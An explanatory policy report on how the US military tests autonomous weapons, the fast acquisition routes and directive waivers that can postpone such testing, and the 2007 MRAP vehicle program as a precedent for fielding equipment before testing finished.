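# Testing Autonomous Weapons Under Wartime Pressure

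## Why militaries test weapons, and what autonomy adds

Militaries normally test a weapon before troops depend on it. In a war, or when one seems near, commanders often want the weapon before testers can finish, and someone has to decide whether to wait. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, make that decision harder because there is more to test and it is less clear what passing a test proves.

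The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes a version of the decision as an example. Commanders want an autonomous system for an upcoming combat operation. Testers have not tested it in some of the conditions it will probably face there, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. Sending it now could save lives. The guidebook raises the question of whether the military can ethically use the system but does not answer it.

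The example reflects real pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that officials building a new US command for drones and robotic weapons want it to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. In June 2026 the White House ordered a rapid update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter what would protect American troops and allies if the new version compressed testing to field weapons faster.

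### Developmental, operational and live-fire tests

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specification, such as whether a drone's camera can pick out a truck at the range set in the contract. The developer or the program office (the military office that buys the system) usually runs it. Engineers control the conditions and can test one part by itself, so they can trace a fault to its source while a redesign is still cheap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee this work on selected programs.

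An operational test checks whether ordinary troops can use the system successfully in realistic combat conditions. An operational test agency, usually part of the armed service that will own the weapon, gives the production model or a close equivalent to trained operators. It adds what a laboratory leaves out, such as bad weather, a simulated enemy and the other equipment the unit relies on. The instruction also limits the manufacturer's role. Its employees may take part only as far as they would support the weapon in a real deployment, so an engineer who will not be at the front cannot help the operator during the test. A drone whose camera passed every developmental test can still fail an operational test because friendly radios interfere with its link or a tired soldier misreads the screen. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly says that technical measures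 of an AI system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

Live-fire tests examine what happens when munitions hit their targets. Testers attack a vehicle with the weapons it is likely to face and study the damage and the injuries the people inside would suffer. They fire munitions at a realistic target, count how many it takes to get the desired effect and, where appropriate, assess the collateral damage. Testing starts with components and normally ends with the complete system loaded for combat. The defense secretary can waive the full-system test as too expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress and propose another way to evaluate the system.

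Congress wrote much of this into law after specific failures. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), legislators created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air defense gun had performed embarrassingly badly in tests. They added live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic trials of how well the Bradley armored vehicle survived attack. The Director's office, called the Pentagon's test office in this report, oversees operational and live-fire testing independently of the buyers and reports to Congress. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity to do this work.

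### Degrees of autonomy

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Most drones now in use meet neither description, or barely meet them. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian first-person-view drone strike at three to six people, including a pilot who steers using the drone's camera. If jamming or terrain cuts the pilot's link to the drone, most of these drones fall or drift off course.

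Terminal guidance deals with the last part of that problem. A person picks the target, and software steers the drone through the end of its flight. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way. A person flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive, and the software could keep pursuing the chosen target without a data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could then correct their flight after losing the signal.

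The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, is further along the scale. Its software can find and track targets and carry out the whole mission while a person supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous only because of policy, which a commander could change quickly. But trials in which a person approved every attack are little evidence of how often the software would have attacked the wrong thing without that approval.

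Weapons that select their own targets are not new. Israel's Harpy has searched for and attacked radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and by the Pentagon's definition it was arguably autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as an autonomous drone, and it can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS nevertheless holds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia the closest. I don't think the two accounts conflict as much as they seem to, and

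 the gap is mostly one of definition. The directive asks only whether the weapon selects and engages targets. CSIS has in mind a system that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, identifies the target and chooses how to strike it.

### Mission failure and wrong-target attack

A weapon can fail to do its job by crashing, losing its target or not exploding, which is a mission failure. It can also work as built and strike friendly forces, civilians or something else it should not, which is a wrong-target attack. The Pentagon wrote its directive mainly to prevent wrong-target attacks. When the first version came out in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the directive's purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", with causes ranging from human error to faulty code and enemy cyber attacks. Senator Gallego's office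 published questions about the same danger in June 2026, asking how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

The two failures remain distinct even when drones are cheap. If a drone is attritable (cheap enough that commanders accept losing many), testing it like a fighter jet seems wasteful, and for mission failure that argument has considerable merit. CNAS argues that test-safety policies should account for the different risk to human life when a system has no crew aboard. But soldiers can still die if they were counting on a strike and the drone fails.

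The argument does not apply to wrong-target attacks, because a drone's low price does not reduce the harm to the people it attacks by mistake. In a case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. Just Security asks whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Suppose the drones are cheap and the brigade expects to lose half of them. Half crash, and the brigade sends more. One of the others, in perfect working order, finds a friendly armored vehicle in the search area and attacks it.

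An autonomous drone can fly past its target or attack something else, and testers can measure these two failures separately. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, includes a measure for each: recall, the share of real targets that the software identifies, and precision, the share of its identifications that are correct.

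Good scores on both recall and precision can still mislead, because precision depends on how common tanks are among the vehicles the software sees. Suppose testers show the software 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles, and it labels 90 of the tanks and 10 of the others as tanks. Recall and precision are both 90 percent. A unit then uses the drone in an area with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles. At the same error rates, the software labels 9 tanks and 11 other vehicles as tanks. Recall stays at 90 percent, but precision falls to 45 percent, so more than half of the vehicles it would attack are not tanks.

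### Why autonomy is harder to test

The operator of an ordinary weapon notices fog or an unexpected bus and adjusts, and testers can take much of that for granted. In an autonomous weapon the software has to adjust, so testers have to check it across all the conditions the weapon might meet. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists ten weather factors alone, including cloud, wind, sun angle and visibility. Ten settings for each would give ten billion combinations, even without terrain, bystanders, friendly units or the enemy. The guidebook estimates that there are "billions to trillions" of possible conditions and scenarios. Testers can run live trials of only a small fraction of these, so they choose a spread of conditions, fill gaps with simulation and calculate how many trials a given level of confidence requires. Simulation is of limited help because simulated environments often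 miss the complexity of real warfare.

Sampling works well when behavior between two tested points resembles behavior at those points. Testers cannot count on this with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that should stop at stop signs but instead stops whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red. It would pass any test in which the only red objects were stop signs. Reading the code would not expose the fault either, because the rule comes from the training data.

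Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers keep some test data secret so that developers cannot tune the software to the test. Developers train the software on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third with the testers, who also hold an independent set that developers never see. This set has no items in common with the others and includes examples unlike those in training, which gives testers some idea of how the weapon will behave when it encounters something new. The manual concentrates on supervised learning (training on labeled examples). As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or generative AI, because test procedures for those were not mature enough.

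Test results also go out of date quickly. Developers update the software often, and training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models. Under the 2023 directive, changes made after the first operational test require further testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. Automated tests make frequent retesting practical for much of the software, but they are a poor replacement for a field trial with troops. Systems that keep learning after deployment would be even harder to test, because they could change after any test. According to the guidebook, such systems are not yet widespread.

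The enemy also has good reason to make the test conditions out of date. Foreign militaries hide their equipment and tactics and spread misleading information about them, so even the testers' secret data set is partly a guess. Once fighting starts, the enemy can repaint vehicles, scatter them or jam signals in a new way. It can also attack the AI directly, so the manual's live-fire procedures cover data poisoning and evasion as well as explosives. Data poisoning corrupts the data used to build a model, while evasion deceives the finished system.

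All of these problems get worse when many drones run the same software, because they share its flaws, whereas human pilots make different mistakes. Suppose twenty drones each have an independent one-in-ten chance of missing their target. The chance that all twenty miss is negligible, and buying more drones is a sensible way to make up for the misses. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the day's light triggers a recognition fault in the shared software, all twenty can miss together, and another hundred drones would not help. If the fault makes the software mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, adding drones leads to more attacks on ambulances.

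## Fast routes to fielding, and which tests each can postpone

The commanders in the Pentagon's guidebook want an autonomous system before testing is finished. American officials have several lawful ways to deliver it faster than the normal process allows. Most of them shorten the testing or postpone part of it until after troops have the weapon. One lets the defense secretary set aside laws that require the testing.

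### The commander's request

The official would usually look first for an urgent operational need, a commander's formal request for equipment whose absence puts lives or a mission at risk. DoD Instruction 5000.81 (December 2019) sets out what happens next. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints the instruction word for word and adds the service's own rules, so the 2019 text still applied in December 2025.

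Someone other than the commander has to validate the request by agreeing that the need is real and urgent. If the need belongs to one service, that service validates it. In the Air Force, the deputy chief of staff for strategy, design and requirements does this. If the need is joint, which usually means it comes from a command drawing on several services, the Joint Staff validates it, and a Pentagon office called the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell then assigns a service to fill it.

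A joint request can be "urgent", for a fight already under way, or "emergent", for one that commanders expect. Forces that are arming quickly but not yet fighting can therefore use the procedure too. The instruction gives priority to troops preparing for "imminent" operations, so who gets priority depends largely on how broadly officials interpret that word.

Validating a request does not show that any particular weapon will meet the need. The program manager must next turn the request into a minimal set of performance thresholds that testers can check. If a brigade asks for a drone that can hit vehicles while the enemy jams its radio, the manager might require hits on seven of ten trucks with the link cut. That threshold covers only the risk that the drone fails its mission. Unless the manager also writes a threshold for friendly and civilian vehicles, the drone can pass without anyone measuring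 how often it attacks them.

### Urgent capability acquisition

The procedure for meeting the request, urgent capability acquisition, should take under two years. A program may cost up to $525 million for research, development and testing, or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The milestone decision authority, the official who approves each stage, checks that the weapon needs little further development, uses proven and available technology and suits a fixed-price contract. This official can grant exceptions to any of these criteria and to the two-year limit. A drone with terminal guidance that already works would meet the criteria fairly easily. Software that selects its own targets might well need an exception, because it would be hard to call it proven in a place where it hasn't been tried.

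DAU's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a web page from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, quotes a preference for an 80 percent solution in seven or eight weeks over a 95 percent solution in two years. Whether that is wise depends on what the missing 20 percent is. Soldiers can plan around a drone that flies eight kilometers instead of the ten they wanted, but many commanders would rather wait than field one that mistakes one friendly vehicle in five for an enemy.

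Urgent programs generally do not need a test and evaluation master plan, the long document in which most programs must set out all their testing. The milestone decision authority may require a short plan giving the schedule, types of test, conditions and equipment. How much more the program must do depends mainly on whether the Pentagon's test office has selected it for oversight.

On a program selected for its oversight, the test office approves the operational and live-fire test plans, which the manager must deliver 60 days before testing starts. That wait alone is longer than the seven or eight weeks in the quotation. On other programs the service approves the testing, and the instruction says only that a program "may require" a rapid operational assessment before deployment. Developers still have to assess performance and safety, but for a small drone program outside the test office's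 oversight, the operational test is the easiest to postpone.

The manager also does not have to fix every fault that testers find, even a safety fault, before troops get the weapon. The milestone decision authority consults the users and the people who validated the need, then decides which faults to fix and which risks to accept. Troops work out tactics to reduce those risks, and the weapon comes with information on its known hazards. This can be reasonable for equipment that protects the people using it, such as the armored vehicles the Pentagon rushed to Iraq in 2007, because a crew can learn about a fault like a sticking door. It is less reasonable for an autonomous weapon, because the operator may be kilometers away and unable to see the fault coming, and the people most at risk from an attack on the wrong target had no part in accepting that risk.

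Before production and deployment, the milestone decision authority consults the test organizations and decides whether the weapon performs satisfactorily. If the program is under the test office's oversight, that office must concur. The office therefore determines which programs need its concurrence when it chooses which ones to oversee. According to GAO, its oversight list included 173 programs in 2025.

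### Checking what the troops received

Postponed tests still need to be done eventually. Under the instruction, a post-deployment assessment follows fielding. An operational test organization should help conduct it in the field where practical, but user feedback can be used instead. Soldiers' feedback is useful for identifying mission failures, since they notice when a drone crashes. It's much weaker evidence about attacks on the wrong target, because the operator may never learn what the drone hit.

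Within a year of the weapon entering service, the service must also appoint an official to analyze what should happen to it. The deadline is for the appointment, so the analysis itself can come later. The official looks at performance, accidents and long-term need, and recommends one of these:

- disposing of the weapon
- keeping it for the current operation, with a fresh decision at least every two years
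- making it a permanent program with its own budget

The service's leadership then has four months to decide. The Department of the Air Force adds that its own programs need continuous monitoring as well as this one-off analysis.

GAO's audits during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan give some reason to doubt that such follow-up happens automatically. In 2010, GAO found that the Pentagon lacked comprehensive, reliable data for tracking the results of its urgent-needs programs, and that the joint process had no formal way to tell senior leaders how well the equipment performed. A year later, it counted at least 31 organizations handling urgent needs and at least $76.9 billion in funding since 2005. These audits predate the current instruction, so they do not show how often the services complete the assessments today.

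Britain built a financial check into its equivalent, the urgent operational requirement. During the same wars, the Treasury generally paid for this equipment from its reserve, outside the defence budget. To keep an item afterward, the Ministry of Defence had to find the money to run it. This gave officials a reason to ask whether each item was worth keeping, although a popular one could still be kept without proper testing.

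### Rapid acquisition authority

If ordinary law stands in the way, the official can ask for rapid acquisition authority, which only the defense secretary or deputy secretary can invoke. According to the Department of the Air Force's reprint, officials should consider it when waiving a law, policy, directive or regulation would greatly speed delivery. The authority also lets the Pentagon spend money on the need without the usual process for moving funds between accounts.

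The authority began in section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2003, and Congress later moved it into title 10 of the US Code as section 3601. The original law required an operational assessment, under expedited procedures that the test office would write. The person deciding on deployment had to be told about any way the equipment fell short of its original requirements, but the Pentagon could not make such a shortfall the determining factor.

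In 2004 Congress went further and let the secretary waive laws and rules on requirements, contracting, and research, development, test and evaluation. This makes rapid acquisition authority the most drastic fast route, since the secretary can remove a testing duty that other officials can only reduce. Congress limits how much money the authority can cover each year. A later amendment gave the test office access to operational records so it can finish evaluating equipment already in use.

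### The middle tier of acquisition

An official with more time, or with no commander's request, may prefer the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created in 2015. *DOD Instruction 5000.80* sets out the Pentagon's rules for it. A rapid prototyping program has five years to produce a prototype that works in an operational setting and leaves troops with something they can use. A rapid fielding program, for technology that needs little more development, must begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years.

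The service that wants a weapon normally approves its own middle tier program. These programs have no cost ceiling, but any big enough to count as major needs approval from the under secretary for acquisition. Middle tier programs avoid much of the Pentagon's usual requirements process. Managers still have to demonstrate the product and evaluate how well it performs for current operations, but services have considerable freedom in how this is done. Test office staff told GAO they feared that services could use the route to avoid some tests.

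| | Urgent capability acquisition | Rapid acquisition authority | Middle tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Service or Joint Staff validates the need; milestone decision authority approves the purchase | Defense secretary or deputy secretary | Usually the service; under secretary for acquisition if the program is major |
| Time limit | Under two years, with exceptions | Under two years when used for an urgent need | Five years |
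| Size limit | $525 million for development and testing, or $3.065 billion for procurement (2020 dollars) | Yearly spending limits in law | No fixed ceiling |
| Tests that remain | Assessment of performance and safety; test office approves plans on programs it oversees | Expedited operational assessment under the original law | Demonstration and evaluation for current operations |
| What can wait or go | Master test plan; some operational testing; repair of known faults | Legal and policy requirements, including some on testing | Much of the usual requirements process; services set much of the test schedule |
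| After fielding | Post-deployment assessment; official appointed within a year to analyze the weapon's future | Test office can use operational records to finish its evaluation | Successful prototypes move to further production or a regular program |

An official can combine these routes, for example by starting the purchase under a joint urgent need, funding it through rapid acquisition authority, and later moving it into a permanent program. Anyone judging the result would need to know which authority covered which decision, because "we used the urgent process" could mean anything from a shorter test plan to a waived law.

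### When a major system goes to war early

Under a separate rule for major programs, section 4171 of title 10 (formerly section 2399), the Pentagon cannot go beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing and Congress has received the test office's report. Troops could still take those first batches to war before then.

If the Pentagon decides to use a major system before the full-production decision, the law requires an early fielding report. The Director must send it to the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees as soon as practicable, with an opinion on whether the testing so far was adequate and whether the results show that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Director may have to say that nobody knows yet whether the system is effective or suitable. Because the report comes after the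 decision to use the system, the Director can use it to warn Congress about a deployment but not to prevent one.

Most cheap drones would not trigger the required report to Congress. When the Pentagon wrote the instruction for urgent capability acquisition, it set the cost limits at the thresholds that then defined a major program, so a weapon on that route is normally too small to qualify as one. The test office can select smaller programs for oversight, but if it does not select a drone program, troops could receive thousands of the drones without Congress receiving the report.

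### New decision-makers for drones

*Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a June memo from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), put one new manager in charge of buying most unmanned systems. The portfolio covers small and medium drones, unmanned ground systems, most unmanned boats, counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarming, but not current major programs. The manager acts as milestone decision authority, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

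So for many autonomous weapons, the official who decides which faults are acceptable now works outside the service that will use them. That could help, since one office would see the same software fault in several drones. But the memo also tells the rest of the department that speed is "paramount".

A November memo on counter-drone weapons adds to the pressure. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the defense secretary had told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction". Officials must also report each case to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Legal reviews still go to the department's general counsel.

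There is a good argument for such a record, because delay can get people killed and those deaths rarely appear in test reports. The urgent-acquisition instruction already has managers weigh the danger to the commander if nothing arrives in time, but it lists this alongside the risks of each proposed weapon. Vincent's account of the memo doesn't describe a similar record for approvals. Officials have to explain in writing why they want another month of tests, but may not have to explain approving a weapon too early until something goes wrong.

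### Waiving the review of an autonomous weapon

The routes described so far apply to trucks and radios as well as drones. Autonomous weapons need further approval under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

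These officials review weapons but do not test them. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plans are realistic. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. They also verify that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, that somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that lawyers have completed a legal review.

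Calling the weapon a prototype does not avoid the review, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding and specifically includes prototypes and middle tier programs. A substantial change to an approved weapon can also require a new review. If developers retrain a tank-hunting drone to hunt supply trucks, its set of targets has changed, and it may need two more approvals. In a war where software changes every few weeks, officials would probably be most tempted to request waivers for these repeat reviews.

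Many weapons skip this step. Semi-autonomous weapons, including most drones with terminal guidance, are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target only objects.

For the rest, the directive lets any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The deputy secretary can waive both rounds of the review.

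The waiver lets the deputy secretary remove the requirement for senior officials to verify that lawyers and testers have done their work, but the duties to conduct legal review and testing remain. A separate section of the directive requires the services to have lawyers check a weapon against domestic and international law before buying or modifying it. The duty to test applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the test office oversees the program.

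Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". The loophole is fairly narrow on paper, because the service must still test the weapon, but it may be wider in practice. The directive calls for "rigorous" and realistic testing without setting a minimum number of trials, so a hurried program could run a short test and say that it had complied. The waiver also removes the senior review, where someone outside the program would be expected to object. The Congressional Research Service notes that the working group supporting the reviewers includes the Pentagon's test office, so skipping the review also removes the occasion for that office's advice.

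No waiver is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none has been granted. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The publication noted that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or some had received waivers. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be subject to the process. Officials can also speed up a review without waiving it. In DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’*, an official working on the Replicator drone initiative described plans to run any required review alongside development.

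Congress has since made waivers harder to keep secret. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must include the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. A unit could receive and use the weapon within those 30 days, so in an emergency Congress might learn of the waiver after the first attacks.

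The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change these rules. In August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 edition, and no replacement appears to have become public since. Section 1061 covers any successor directive, so Congress would still hear about waivers under a new edition. But the section does not require the Pentagon to keep the senior review, and if the new edition drops it, there will be no waivers to report.

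## Deciding what to test first, as the MRAP program did

An official who has chosen a fast route still has to decide which tests to run before troops get the weapon and which can wait. The US military made that decision in 2007, when it rushed thousands of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, to Iraq and Afghanistan. An MRAP is an armored truck with a high, V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below away from the crew. MRAPs are not autonomous, but the program is a well-documented case of fielding equipment before testing was finished, and officials behind the Replicator drone initiative later cited it as a precedent.

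### From request to delivery

Marine commanders asked for 1,169 MRAP vehicles in February 2005. Roadside bombs had become the insurgents' main weapon, and the Marines' Humvees had flat bottoms that took the full force of a bomb buried in the road. That August the Marine Corps stopped processing the request. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010) explains that the Corps had apparently settled on Humvees with more armor, which factories were already making. Commanders asked again in 2006, this time through the joint process, and the first contract followed that November, 21 months after the original request.

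The program moved quickly after that. A Navy official approved production in February 2007, and in May Robert Gates, the defense secretary, made MRAPs the Pentagon's top acquisition priority. The program reached initial operational capability in October. By July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204 vehicles, for which Congress had provided about $22.7 billion, according to *Defense Acquisitions* by GAO's Michael Sullivan (2009).

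### Blast first, breakdowns later

The Pentagon invited companies to offer vehicles they had already developed. It signed contracts with nine of them and agreed to buy at least four vehicles from each for testing. In March 2007, testers at the Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland began driving the vehicles and setting off explosives against them. They raised the difficulty over three phases of developmental testing, and the later phases overlapped with the operational tests. Michael Sullivan's production figures show how far the factories had got by the start of each stage.

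| Stage | Began | What testers examined | MRAPs built by the end of that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental phase 1 | March 2007 | Minimum blast protection, basic driving, a short trial by troops | 29 |
| Developmental phase 2 | About May 2007 | The full level of protection wanted, longer drives, radios and other electronics | 137 |
| Developmental phase 3 | July 2007 | Newer threats, lightning, electromagnetic pulse, decontamination, 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle | 349 |
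| Operational tests | October 2007 | Missions with ordinary troops in Arizona | 1,278 |

Orders far exceeded production. According to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), the Pentagon ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. When the last of those tests finished in June 2008, manufacturers had built almost 10,000 vehicles.

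The first phase mostly tested whether a vehicle would keep its crew alive. Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam (2008), in *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program*, describe it as about 90 percent survivability and 10 percent automotive performance. A vehicle could have no deficiencies in protection, but it could pass with minor ones in how it drove and how well soldiers and marines could use it. Testers did not yet know which radios and bomb jammers each service would install, so they loaded the vehicles with equivalent weight. They left until later the questions of whether a vehicle would keep running for months and whether mechanics could get parts for it.

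Testing in this order was sensible. Blast protection was the reason for buying the vehicle, and a crew can't safely discover that its hull is weak, but it will soon notice a bad gearbox and can usually call for a tow.

The program also spent money to make testing faster. Aberdeen put $12 million into its blast ranges and tripled their capacity in about three months. It eventually had 45 test dummies, up from eight, and 58 MRAPs. With several vehicles, testers can drive some while blowing up others, instead of having to finish driving a single prototype first. (Cheap drones should make this even easier.) Manufacturers kept engineers at the site to pass each result straight to their designers.

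A few months of testing turned out to be a much better guide to which vehicles to buy than a manufacturer's reputation. The Pentagon placed some production orders before the vehicles had passed even the first phase of testing. It ordered 100 from Oshkosh, an experienced maker of military trucks that officials considered low-risk, and 60 from a newer company, Protected Vehicles. None of them reached the troops as MRAPs. Blakeman and colleagues count 160 unusable vehicles at a cost of $23 million, or about a tenth of one percent of the program's funding. GAO counted only 110, probably because Protected Vehicles built just 11 of its 60. Officials had passed over Navistar for the first orders because its bolted-together design looked risky, but its vehicle passed the tests and the company became the largest supplier.

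### What the later tests found

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judges whether a unit can carry out its missions with a system (effectiveness), whether the system is reliable and maintainable enough for combat (suitability), and whether it protects its crew (survivability). *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, DOT&E's report for fiscal 2008, found all six versions effective and survivable. Two of them, the RG-33L and the RG-31, were not suitable because they broke down too often. The RG-33L was also hard to tow. The makers of these two versions accounted for about 2,800 of the 14,173 vehicles on order by mid-2008. The Army's own evaluators, however, rated every version suitable "with limitations".

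The test office accepted that the need in Iraq justified the rush, but it complained that fielding the vehicles after "minimal testing" left little opportunity to change the designs.

Driving off-road was the more expensive problem. MRAPs did well on roads, which suited much of the work in Iraq, but Afghanistan had few good roads. In September 2008 the program bought 822 of a smaller, lighter Navistar model, the Dash, to improve mobility. The Army finished the Dash's operational test in December 2009, 15 months after the purchase. DOT&E's *MRAP Family of Vehicles*, covering fiscal 2010, found that the Dash could not cross open country and was neither effective nor suitable for the war in Afghanistan. It averaged 121 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission, against a requirement of 600.

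If such failures come at a steady average rate, a Dash had about a 44 percent chance of finishing a 100-mile trip without one, compared with about 85 percent for a vehicle that met the requirement. Testers could notice a gap that wide quickly. In a thousand miles of driving, they would expect about eight failures from the Dash and one or two from a vehicle that met the requirement.

The remedy was a new suspension. By September 2009 the program had bought 1,283 suspension kits for other MRAP models, according to DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Family of Vehicles*, and Force Protection's Cougars did well off-road with the kits installed. Gansler and colleagues put the price of a Cougar retrofit at around $160,000. At that price the kits would cost about $205 million, roughly nine times what the program lost on the vehicles it never fielded.

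Testers had also concentrated on blasts over other dangers to the crew. The height that protected people from blasts made the vehicles prone to tipping over, and rollovers came to account for the vast majority of MRAP accidents. In 2008 three Special Forces soldiers drowned when their MRAP rolled into a river in Afghanistan. The military added training on avoiding rollovers, but it couldn't do much about the height.

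Despite these faults, the program office reported in November 2009 that 97 percent of MRAPs in Iraq and 90 percent in Afghanistan were ready for use, although keeping them running took many contractors and parts for 35 to 40 variants. On the whole, the decision to leave reliability for later looks defensible for Iraq. Delayed testing looks much harder to defend for the Dash, because the program bought that model for its mobility and then tested its mobility late.

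Testers drove the program's next vehicle, the lighter M-ATV, somewhat more before fielding. According to DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected All Terrain Vehicle (MRAP-ATV)*, they planned 2,000 miles of reliability driving before the first unit received it in October 2009. The operational test still came two months later.

### How many lives the vehicles saved

Officials credited MRAPs with cutting casualties from roadside bombs by roughly three-quarters. AFP's *Mine resistant vehicles save soldiers lives* (2008) quotes Pentagon figures showing that bombs had killed or wounded 6 percent of the troops in the MRAPs they hit, compared with 22 percent in armored Humvees.

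Later claims were larger and harder to reconcile. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, said that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in Humvees (Breaking Defense, 2012). The military once estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives. A year later, its figure for Afghanistan was a little over 2,000, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*.

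The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan (not GAO's Sullivan) asked whether fewer soldiers died in the units that received the vehicles. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, used restricted Army data on 424 units over 71 months. In simplified form, their model was:

deaths in a unit in a month = a₁ × light vehicles + a₂ × medium vehicles + a₃ × heavy vehicles + other factors

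The other factors included the province, the month and the makeup of the unit, so that the effects of a bad month in Baghdad, for example, would not be attributed to the vehicles. The effect of replacing one medium vehicle with a heavy one is a₃ − a₂. Security rules stopped the economists from naming the vehicles in the paper, but in *Foreign Affairs* they compared MRAPs with factory-armored Humvees.

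Over three years a heavy vehicle cost $780,000 to buy, ship and run, and a medium one $345,000. Replacing 100 medium vehicles with heavy ones therefore cost an extra $1.21 million a month. If preventing a death is worth $7.5 million, the heavy vehicles had to prevent 0.161 more deaths a month than the medium ones, or about one every six months, to justify the money. Rohlfs and Sullivan found a difference close to zero for infantry units. But medium vehicles seemed to be worth their cost when they replaced light ones.

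In *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, Christopher Lamb (2017) objects that the study leaves out wounded soldiers, and that replacing a vehicle full of experienced troops costs more than an MRAP. This is a fair criticism of the study's cost per life saved, although the economists did estimate effects on injuries separately. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps scientist who had blown the whistle on the delay, wanted researchers to compare casualties attack by attack instead. In their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) agree that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP. But comparing attacks misses any shift by insurgents toward attacking troops on foot, and any extra risks taken by troops who felt safer. Rohlfs and Sullivan also concede that the Army's totals had missed a limited number of early MRAPs.

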